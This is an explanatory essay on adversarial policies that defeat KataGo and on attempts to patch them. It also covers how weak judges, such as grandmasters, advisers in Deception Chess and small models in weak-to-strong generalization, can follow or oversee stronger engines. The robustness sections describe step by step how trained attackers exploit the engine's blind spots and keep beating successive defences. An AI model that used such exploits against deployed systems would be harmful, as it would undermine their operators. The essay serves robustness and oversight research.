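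That is a large improvement, but the attacker had trained against KataGo and never against the hybrid. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost few games to the original attacker, but lost most games to a version trained against it. Ju and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted who would own the points in these positions at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The hybrid reduced the mean squared error from 2.58 to 1.07 and was confidently wrong much less often. But since the correct answers are almost all −1 or 1, a network that always output 0, for undecided, would do at least as well, with an error of about 1.

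### Self-play with a single partner

In theory, a form of self-play can remove every weakness that an opponent could exploit, but it is not enough for each new program to beat the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock would be replaced by one that always plays paper, then by one that always plays scissors, and then by one that always plays rock again. An opponent who knows what any of these programs will play can beat it every time.

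In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player instead chooses the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Over many rounds, both players' averages approach one third rock, one third paper and one third scissors, and no opponent can gain an advantage over that mixture. In any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Each strategy in that pair has an exploitability of zero.

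The proof assumes that each player finds the best possible reply in every round. KataGo's training only finds a somewhat better player, through games against a nearly identical opponent. If that opponent also misjudges rings, it will often play elsewhere when it could capture one. The ring's owner then goes unpunished for neglecting it, and the training data contain few examples of the capture. Self-play therefore probably worsens the shortage of examples. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause for much the same reason. They suggest that a single opponent with the same strength and way of thinking gives the program too little reason to explore.

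Self-play may also train away habits that would have protected the program. Partway through its training, the cyclic attacker was beating KataGo's later networks by trapping large groups when they played without search, but winning less and less against a very early network. After studying the games, Wang and colleagues concluded that the early network probably wasn't detecting the traps. It played many defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group. Stronger networks had learned to skip such moves because they are usually a waste.

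But a network can have this weakness without self-play. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned only from human games, and the attack still succeeded against it 70% of the time. Large rings are rare in human games too. Together, the experiments suggest that networks make the error mainly because they see few large rings in training and what they learn about ordinary groups does not carry over to rings. Convolution may make the error easier to learn, and self-play probably makes it harder to correct. This explanation is still an inference, because nobody has traced the calculation that produces the error.

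### Whether strong play becomes transitive

Before the attack, there was a general reason to expect self-play to work well enough at KataGo's level. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares games such as Go to a spinning top. Height represents playing strength, and the width at each height represents how many rock-paper-scissors cycles there are among strategies of that strength. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards perfect play, so the strongest players should mostly form a simple ranking.

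In Go, a circle of strategies, each beating the next, can provably contain at least 2^1000 strategies. Two players can use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are using, then play out a result fixed in advance for that pairing. They can exchange at least 1,000 bits this way before the game is decided. Nobody would really play like this, and such strategies would be weak.

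The narrow top, however, is a hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues support it with samples of strategies from nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with most of the circular results at middle ratings. But none of the xiangqi players had played a million games to learn to beat one particular opponent, so such data could easily miss a circle like the one formed by KataGo, its attacker and a novice.

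Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the idea that play at KataGo's level is mostly transitive. A defender of the spinning-top model could reply that only near-perfect players belong at the top, and that KataGo isn't one. In the strictest version of the model, every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one, so KataGo, the attacker and the novice would all have to be in the same layer. This reply saves the model but makes it much less useful, because a program's record against ordinary opponents would no longer show whether it had risen above the levels where players beat each other in a circle.

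### Nim, chess, Dota and poker

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Other games provide some evidence on whether they are, though most of it isn't directly comparable.

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The complete solution fits in a few lines. A player writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. Heaps of 3, 5 and 7, for example, are 011, 101 and 111. The first two columns contain two 1s each and the last contains three, so taking one counter from any heap is a winning move.

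Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It did well on small boards but could not handle ten heaps or more. On large boards its value head was no better than guessing. Who is winning at Nim depends on parity, and whether a total is odd or even depends on every number in it, so if one heap is hidden, the others give no clue about who is winning. In Go or chess, part of the board usually gives some indication.

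Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best result from the normal starting position against any opponent, from an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. If a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by removing the heap of two. After that, every move takes a single counter, so neither player can change the result. A program could therefore become a champion by memorising one move. But if some of the single counters are already gone, the right first move depends on whether the number left is odd or even, which the program may never have learned. KataGo isn't even a champion in this sense, because the attacker beats it from an empty board.

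Nim shows that a simple solution can be hard for a network to learn. But it is an extreme case, because the program fails in ordinary play and not just in rare positions. The failure also depends on what the network is given. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* reports that a network shown only the current position stays near chance, while one also shown the previous position can learn how to answer the opponent's last move.

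Zhou and Riis also give examples from chess. In a game against Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves, even after searching more than a million positions. A conventional engine would normally find such a mate almost at once. In another position, which the researchers designed to work like Nim, Leela's policy head gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, but a few search visits were enough to correct the error. These examples show that a strong chess program can have blind spots, but not that an opponent could steer games into them, as KataGo's attacker does.

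Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, a program for the team battle game Dota 2. The program trained mainly by self-play, but Dota is so different from Go that we can't learn much about rings from those exploits.

The poker results are more precise. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) estimated how much a worst-case opponent could win from several programs, including the second- and third-best in that year's computer poker competition. All of them could lose more than a player who folds every hand. In a two-player game, that player alternates between losing the small blind and the big blind, for an average loss of 0.75 big blinds per hand. Programs that simplified the game by treating similar cards as equivalent could lose more than 3 big blinds per hand.

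These poker programs were not superhuman, and their weaknesses came largely from simplifying the game. Programs that kept all the cards distinct had to consider fewer bet sizes, which opponents could also exploit. A large gap between average-case and worst-case performance is therefore not limited to Go or to AlphaZero-style training. But fixing KataGo's trouble with rings of stones would not help a poker program that ignores most bet sizes.

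## Attempts to remove the blind spot

If KataGo misjudges rings mainly because it has seen too few of them, training it on more should help. This is called adversarial training, in which a system trains on the positions or opponents that defeated it. David Wu began doing this with KataGo in December 2022, and FAR AI later tried a more intensive version. Both efforts worked against the attacks used in training, but each time researchers then trained a new attacker that could beat the updated system.

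### Adding rings to self-play

Wu created a set of positions based on the original attacker's games, with the rings already on the board, and had 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from them. KataGo played both sides as usual, so the result of each game provided training evidence for the value head about whether the ring would survive. When online players found other rings that KataGo misjudged, Wu added positions with those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

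By May 2023 the original attack had mostly stopped working. FAR AI's page *Early adversarial training* reports that the new network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original attacker. The attacker had won all its test games against the 2022 network when that network also played without search.

The researchers then resumed training the attacker, this time against the new network. After another 168 million training steps, the attacker won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

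Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much of this training. Their attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo had learned to handle many other versions, so the attacker had to specialise in one that still worked.

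In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attacker's games to KataGo's training. By May the attacker's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another attacker, which made a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training it because games against an opponent that searches so much take a lot of computation, not because it had stopped improving.

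Kellin Pelrine learned both of these attacks from the game records. He failed more than 20 times with the fixed inner shape against the December network at 512 visits, then won by making his last threat against the ring look like an ordinary, valuable capture somewhere else. He won with the larger ring on his third attempt, against the same network at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

Testing the December 2023 network also revealed a weakness unrelated to rings. The researchers had started one attacker from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it learned to trap rings, hoping it would explore more widely. This attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

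The attack depends on positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier arrangement of stones on the board, regardless of whose turn it is. Without such a rule, two players could capture and recapture forever.

Suppose A, B and C are three points in a row next to one of the attacker's dead groups. KataGo has a stone on B, and A and C are empty.

1. KataGo plays on A. Its two stones now have only one liberty, at C.
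2. The attacker plays on C and captures both stones. The new stone's only liberty is at B.
3. KataGo would like to play on B and capture that stone. But this would leave one KataGo stone on B with A and C empty, which is exactly the position before step 1, so superko forbids it.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the attacker plays on B, which turns A into an eye.

If the attacker's dead group already has one eye, the gift provides a second and the group lives. KataGo can still recapture if it first plays a threat elsewhere that the attacker must answer, because the extra stones change the board and make the recapture legal. The attack therefore works best when there are few such threats.

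*Positional adversarial training*, another FAR AI page, follows one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98%. At move 206 it harmlessly offered the attacker two stones, and it kept making similar offers. At move 263 the attacker made an eye at the top of the board, which meant that another offer there would save the attacker's group. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

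The gift works only because superko rules forbid the recapture. KataGo had trained with these rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves they forbid, but Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change with the superko rule. His best guess is that the network learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters and because similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games.

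More search helps much more against the gift attack than against rings, because the damage comes only two or three moves after the mistake, while a ring may be lost long before it is captured. The gift attacker's win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack only against KataGo at one visit per move. After Wu added gift positions to the training games, the attacker lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

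Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge the gift positions. The weakness had probably existed for years, and more practice with rings would not have revealed it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A developer who fixes one attack at a time will always be behind attackers, so Tseng and colleagues tried to run through many rounds of attack and defence before anyone else could attack the program. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the attacker that had beaten it. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender against a frozen copy of the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it.

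The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. Because it learned only from its own moves, a game against the attacker produced half as much data as a self-play game. The attacker's share of the data was therefore

(0.18 × 0.5) / (0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82) ≈ 10%

In preliminary tests, a share of 20% or more often made the program much weaker at ordinary Go, while 5% or less slowed its progress against the attacker.

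At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on. It also beat the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But the defenders rarely won every game, even though the attackers played in a way any amateur could punish.

Every attacker continued to use rings. The group inside the ring changed most: it was very large in one round, small in others, and sometimes involved ko fights. A person who knows how to beat one version of the attack almost certainly knows how to beat them all, but the defenders had to learn each version more or less separately.

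The ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of its games against the final defender when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. During training, the attacker had never faced a defender using more than 512 visits.

That attacker had developed alongside the defender for nine rounds, an advantage that an outsider wouldn't have. The researchers therefore trained two more attackers that had access only to the finished defender. One started from the same early version as the gift attacker and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It led the defender to build a ring held together by bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. A joint is normally safe because if the opponent plays one point in the gap, the owner can play the other. The attacker threatened a joint when the ring was nearly out of liberties. The defender connected,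 which filled one of its last liberties, and lost the whole ring on the next move. The defender could have saved the ring by capturing any of several loose stones nearby.

The other new attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. But at 4,096 visits the two attackers won only 4% and 5% of games, so the nine rounds protected the defender when it could search enough. The rounds also made the defender slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The original network beat it in 66% of their games at 4,096 visits, a gap of about 107 Elo points.

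### What "robust" could mean

A win rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a defence has succeeded, because it depends on how long the attacker trained and how much the defender searches. Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness.

**Human robustness** compares the program with a person of ordinary skill. The definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything and can hand some of the program's decisions to that person. The program is human-robust if the observer can never find a moment when the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. The word "intentionally" excludes beginners who happen to prevent an attack by capturing stones that are already dead, a protection they would lose as they improved.

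None of the defended programs is human-robust. An amateur could capture the stones inside the ring in time, and would not offer the gift. But the definition leaves a hard task to the observer, since a real judge watching a 300-move game would also have to notice when to overrule a program that is nearly always right.

**Training-compute robustness** is the least computing needed to train a successful attacker. For a program π and a level *p*, it is

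R(π, p) = min { compute used to train an attacker that beats π in at least 1 − p of games }

where the attacker may not use more computing per move than π does. If *p* is 0.5, the attacker must win half its games. Nobody can calculate the minimum, because there may always be a cheaper attack that no one has tried. Each successful attack gives an upper limit. Even without a clever attack, R(π, 0.5) can't exceed the cost of training π, because a second copy of π would win half the games.

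**Inference-compute robustness** measures how quickly the program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more, compared with how quickly they improve against a copy of the program whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps less against the attacker, the program is poor at finding its own mistakes. All the defended programs fail this test against their strongest attackers, but they do fairly well against the gift attacker and the one that used bamboo joints.

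### What attack and defence cost

The last column of this table compares the computation used to train each attacker, including the earlier attackers it built on, with the computation used to train its opponent.

| Defended program | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring on the side | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
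| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Final defender of nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Final defender of nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Final defender of nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

These percentages understate how much computing the attacks took relative to the defenses, because most of the computing on the defending side went into teaching KataGo to play Go. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 V100 days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the defenders, so fixing a known weakness took much less computing than finding the next one.

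This offers the defender limited reassurance. Defending a program this way requires finding the attacks first, so the resources spent on practice attackers count as part of the defence, whereas an outsider needs only one attack that works.

### Whether a higher price is good enough

An imperfect defence can still be useful. *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, says that finding the new attacks took more computing than attacking an undefended KataGo. The clearest example is the bamboo-joint attacker, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits after using 1,401 V100 GPU-days in total. By contrast, the original attacker quickly learned to beat KataGo at high visits once it found a working strategy.

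But finding an attack did not always take more compute. The bamboo-joint attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 V100 days, less than the original attacker needed to learn to beat the undefended program. It progressed slowly at higher visits, but that doesn't rule out an attack there. The original attacker also made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it suddenly improved, and the ninth attacker did win at high visits.

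Most of the effort also goes into finding an attack the first time, and others can then build on it or copy it. The attacker with the larger ring started from an earlier attacker and needed only 293 more V100 days. Pelrine then studied its games and used the same idea with no computer help during play. The defences probably did more to make attacks hard to find than to make them hard to use.

### Updating the program as attacks appear

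These attackers mostly trained against a frozen opponent, but developers can update a program that is in use. The changes of February 2024, for example, took about three months to nearly eliminate two attacks that had been winning most of their games.

Routine updates offer less protection. The attacker with the fixed inner shape trained against a series of KataGo networks released between August and December 2023. Those networks were already learning from rings, but the attacker's win rate dropped substantially only after Wu added positions from the attacker's games. Attacks can also carry over between programs. The ninth attacker had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, yet it won 36% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

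An update can stop an attack only after someone has noticed it. Updating a Go program as attacks appear is sensible because the program loses only a few games in the meantime, but this approach would be bad for a system whose first failure could do serious harm. This approach also works poorly when an attacker can download the program and practise in private, as anyone can with KataGo.

### Remedies that nobody has tested in Go

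Tseng and colleagues think training against enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. Nobody knows how many would be enough. The nine attackers in their experiment took an average of 568 V100 GPU-days each. At that rate, a thousand attackers would take 568,000 GPU-days, about 14 times the computing KataGo had used by May 2024.

They therefore suggest looking for ways to produce attacks with less computation. In latent adversarial training, for example, researchers alter the numbers inside a network until it makes a mistake, then train it to resist such changes. This avoids playing out whole games to find each mistake. But some of the altered states may not correspond to any real position, so the network could learn to resist changes that would never arise in a game.

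Another proposal is to replace ordinary self-play. Policy-space response oracles, a method from 2017, keeps a population of strategies and repeatedly trains a new one to beat a mixture of the others. An opponent that specialises in rings could then arise during training and stay in the population. But each new strategy is a kind of attacker, so the computation needed to find attacks might remain a problem. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a different method that aims for a Nash equilibrium. The method has worked in Stratego, which has a far larger game tree than Go, but that doesn't show it would remove every blind spot from a Go program.

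The researchers also suggest defences that change while the program is in use, so that it can adapt as an opponent learns to beat it.

### KataGo in late 2026

In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings vary in too many ways for hand-made examples to cover. A program may judge nearly every known ring correctly and still lose most of its games to an opponent that steers towards the exceptions.

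The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed a lot since then. In July 2026, just after the match with Shin Jin-seo, KataGo's developers released stronger networks, which were the first transformers the program officially supported. They began moving self-play to transformers in late August, and KataGo's highest-rated network is now a transformer. In September they said that training problems were probably still holding these networks back.

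No one appears to have published an attack on KataGo's transformers. FAR AI's own transformer lost most of its games to a retrained ring attacker, so switching to a transformer is unlikely to remove the blind spot by itself. But KataGo's transformers have presumably also trained on Wu's special positions, which FAR AI's had not. The combination may work better than either change alone. Testing this would require training a new attacker against KataGo's transformers, since beating the old attackers would show only that the networks had learned to stop known attacks.

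## Whether judges can be taught or helped to follow a stronger player

Besides repairing an engine, people can deal with its errors by improving the judge. Judges can study the engine's play until they understand more of its moves, or they can ask stronger advisers. Researchers have also tried having a weak judge teach a stronger player. Nearly all of this work tests whether judges can recognise good moves, and very little of it tests whether they can find a flaw like KataGo's trouble with rings.

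### Professional Go since AlphaGo

Go professionals have studied with engines for almost a decade, and their game records show how much they have improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo estimated the chance of winning after each human move and after the move it would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the higher the human move scored for quality.

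Quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose steeply. *Computers and chess masters* describes a related study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the rise began only when a free engine of the new type came out in early 2017. The gain levelled off at about two percentage points within two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol a year before that engine came out, so professionals already had some superhuman games to study. But a game record shows only the moves, while an engine on a player's own computer also shows the lines it searched and how it evaluates them, for any position the player enters. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concludes that seeing this reasoning seems to improve people's decisions.

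Something else could have changed in 2017, so the best evidence that engines caused the improvement comes from Go players in the South Korean army. According to *Computers and chess masters*, those without access to the new engines did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Soldiers presumably also had less time to practise, which may explain part of the difference.

Professionals had evidently learned something they could apply in new positions, and had not simply memorised the engine's moves. Shin and colleagues found that human moves improved even among the roughly 60% that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game, so players could not have memorised the position. Players also replied better just after an opponent had departed from the engine's preferred line.

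Players also became more willing to experiment. A move counted as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game contained. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves by comparable players at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves improved by 0.52 points more than that, which left novel moves only about 0.09 points behind.

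All of these scores come from KataGo, and the players had trained with KataGo or similar engines. KataGo is a strong judge, but its mistakes are not independent of the players', so a professional who picked up one of its errors would score higher for it. Guid and Bratko's arithmetic shows that even a weak judge can rank players correctly if its mistakes are independent of theirs. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* therefore goes too far when it argues that only a superhuman engine can measure the players' progress because an engine at human level could not recognise the improvement.

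Some evidence that players and engines are converging on good play, and not just on each other, comes from before the engines existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a comparison of an AlphaGo Zero-style program with 300 years of human games. The program's agreement with human moves increased over that period, most steeply from 2017, though nobody could have copied the program before then. According to David Silver's account in Dharna and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over the centuries. It did so during 40 days of self-play, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study and play.

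The study by Shin and colleagues is therefore good evidence that experts can learn to play, and presumably to judge, more like a superhuman engine in ordinary positions. It provides no evidence about hidden flaws, since it stops at move 60, well before KataGo lost its ring of stones in the game that Pelrine analysed. Professionals also remain weaker than the engines despite what they have learned. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the match was meant to show how much people can improve with AI's help, but Shin Jinseo still needed two handicap stones.

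### AlphaZero's ideas and four grandmasters

The Go professionals chose for themselves what to study. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess ideas that AlphaZero uses but people don't, and then to teach these ideas to some of the world's best players.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer of AlphaZero's network. To find one, they start from a position and take two lines from AlphaZero's search, one that it preferred and one that it considered clearly worse. If z⁺ stands for the network's activations at some point along the preferred line and z⁻ for those at the same point along the worse one, they look for weights *v* such that

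v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The product v · z adds up the activations after multiplying each by its weight, so it measures how strongly the concept is present. Many lists of weights would satisfy these conditions. The method picks one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero and so leaves out irrelevant activations. It can also reverse the inequality to find things that AlphaZero is trying to avoid.

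The positions came from AlphaZero's own games. Schut and colleagues kept those where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because the difference in moves should reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would score only about 61% against the weaker, so the move it preferred in any one position may not have been the better one.

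Most of the concepts found this way were useless or already familiar. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

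The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and worked out the main patterns of activation in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reproduce it more accurately than the grandmasters' patterns, however many patterns they used. That removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

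The four grandmasters, who included current and former world champions, first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
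|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The paper reports a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth grandmaster, which would fit 7 of 16 better.) Overall, the success rate rose from 25% to 47%.

One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, though the detour looks like a waste of time. In the line that follows, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and gets the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand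 and two of four afterwards, and described a similar idea in another puzzle as useful but "not natural."

The improvement is encouraging, but it is based on about 100 answers. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the scores changed by whole puzzles and the changes add up to 11, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain would still be larger than chance normally produces, but by a much smaller margin than the reported error implies.

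The study also had no control group of grandmasters who looked at other AlphaZero games between the two tests. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for strange moves, though they think this is less likely with professionals. Puzzles were assigned to the tests at random, so those in the final test may also have been easier by chance. The teachability filter, which tested programs, did include a comparison with random positions, so the evidence that the concepts are specific and learnable is stronger for machines than for people.

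An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. If AlphaZero had a blind spot, a grandmaster who learned to share it would have scored higher. The experiment therefore tested whether strong judges could follow strong play, and it could not have revealed a flaw in AlphaZero's play.

Other work suggests that an engine's reasoning gets harder to follow closer to where it makes its decisions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may have replaced these ideas with others, or they may still contain them in a form their method didn't detect.

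### Endgames that experts could not master

Schut and colleagues' filters kept only ideas that a weaker program could learn from a few examples. Donald Michie, chief scientist at the Turing Institute in Glasgow in the 1980s, was interested in knowledge that would fail that test. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) call a subject "ultra-complex" if no human concepts are adequate to it and no expert could construct any. A computer might be able to look up correct play in such a subject, but people could not understand it without help.

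Michie and Hayes-Michie's example was the chess endgame of two bishops against a knight. Textbooks held that the weaker side could draw by setting up a well-known defensive formation. In 1983 a computer's complete analysis showed that the bishops always win, even against that formation. John Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost scholar of endgames, studied this ending with the help of the resulting database, and the researchers later tested him on it. He was able to master only part of the ending.

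This was a stricter test than the one AlphaZero's grandmasters took, because the database contained the correct result for every position rather than a strong program's evaluations. (Michie and Hayes-Michie point out that even a database needs checking, and that the only known way to do this was to build another from scratch.) But Roycroft was one person, and someone with more time or a better teacher might have got further. Anyone with the database can also still check play in the ending, even though Roycroft failed to master it.

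The researchers moved on to queen against two bishops, which they expected to be even harder. They sent 13 grandmasters a winning line of the maximum length, 71 moves, and asked them to divide it into phases and describe what was happening. Three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the other ten were "apparently awed by the complexity". That may be true, but strong players also have other reasons not to answer a long questionnaire.

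Michie proposed that the computer should invent the missing concepts and teach them. He and Hayes-Michie argued that experts can't put most of their skill into words and that they teach apprentices largely through well-chosen examples. A program might learn from examples too, and then state what it had learned as rules that both people and machines could read. They considered it dangerous to automate tasks such as air-traffic control without such rules.

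Their program, CIGOL, was a long way from doing this for a 71-move win. Its test was to learn when a position with two kings and a rook is illegal. The user gave it two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. The program proposed a rule that was too broad, and the user rejected it. It then invented a relation between the kings' row numbers, which were 4 and 5 in one position and 5 and 6 in the other, and the user named this relation "adjacent". Adjacency is a real concept, and the program found it without being told to look for it, but any beginner already knows it.

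Schut and colleagues came much closer to Michie's aim 37 years later, although they taught only with examples and their method produces no written rule. Their results don't refute Michie, because their filter for teachability would have removed any ultra-complex concepts along with the useless ones. Nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on the concepts that were removed.

### Advisers who may be lying

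A judge who can't understand a move may still be able to ask someone who does, but it is hard to know whom to believe. Volunteers on the forum LessWrong tested this in a game described in *Deception Chess*. A player faced the engine Komodo 12 with three advisers, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. Someone outside the game assigned the roles at random and privately told each adviser their role.

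A single game can't show whether such advice helps. Suppose a player with an honest adviser beats the engine 80% of the time, and adding two lying advisers reduces that to 50%. Researchers would need roughly 40 games with the liars and 40 without them to have a good chance of detecting even this large a difference. The engine must also be strong enough to beat the unaided player and weak enough to lose to the honest adviser, or the result will depend more on the engine than on the advice.

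The game still shows why the player's task is hard. Counting votes doesn't work, since the liars are in the majority. They also don't have to lie often. If they try one bad suggestion on each of ten moves and the player detects 95% of them, at least one will still succeed in about 40% of games, because 0.95^10 is about 0.60. But a whole game gives the player evidence that a single question would not. The player will be less likely to listen to an adviser whose suggestion lost a knight three moves later. People who rely on advice about one important decision don't get this kind of feedback until it is too late.

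An honest adviser's best resource is an argument the player can check. If a liar recommends a move that loses a rook, the honest adviser can show how the opponent would win it, and even a weak player can follow the moves on the board. This doesn't work nearly as well for a long-term sacrifice like AlphaZero's. The honest adviser then has to ask for trust, as the liars do.

Of the experiments discussed here, *Deception Chess* comes closest to testing whether a judge can detect a flaw, because some of the advice was bad and the player had to work out which. But the liars knew that their advice was bad, and someone else was ready to contradict them. KataGo misjudged its rings without any deception, and Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would probably have made the same error, so asking them for a second opinion would not have helped a judge.

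### A weak teacher and a stronger pupil

In all of these cases the judge tries to keep up with the player. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked what happens if the judge doesn't keep up and trains the player anyway. They used a small language model in place of the human judge and trained a larger one on its answers. The larger model might copy the small one's mistakes, or it might treat the answers as a rough indication of the intended task and do better than the small model could.

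One of their tasks used chess puzzles, in which the model had to give the best move in a position. The researchers trained the small model on correct solutions and had it answer a new set of puzzles. They then trained the larger model on those answers, mistakes included. To find out what the larger model was capable of, they also trained a copy of it on the correct solutions. The share of the gap that the pupil recovers is

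share recovered = (pupil − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy on unseen puzzles and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy with the correct solutions. If the teacher solves 40%, the pupil 50% and the copy 60%, the pupil has recovered half the gap.

In chess, the result depended heavily on how far apart the two models were in size. Pupils with the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, while pupils close in size to their teachers could recover more than 40%. With the same teacher, larger pupils recovered a smaller share. On a set of ordinary language tasks, larger pupils instead recovered a larger share, and the largest sometimes recovered more than half. The chess result is discouraging because a person judging a superhuman engine is a weak teacher with a very strong pupil.

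The researchers got better results in chess by having the small model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a still larger one, and so on up to the final pupil. Accuracy then kept rising with the pupil's size instead of levelling off. Teaching in stages made little difference on the language tasks. Go would offer many intermediate teachers, since KataGo's developers have published networks of many different strengths, but the pupils of those networks would inherit the trouble with rings.

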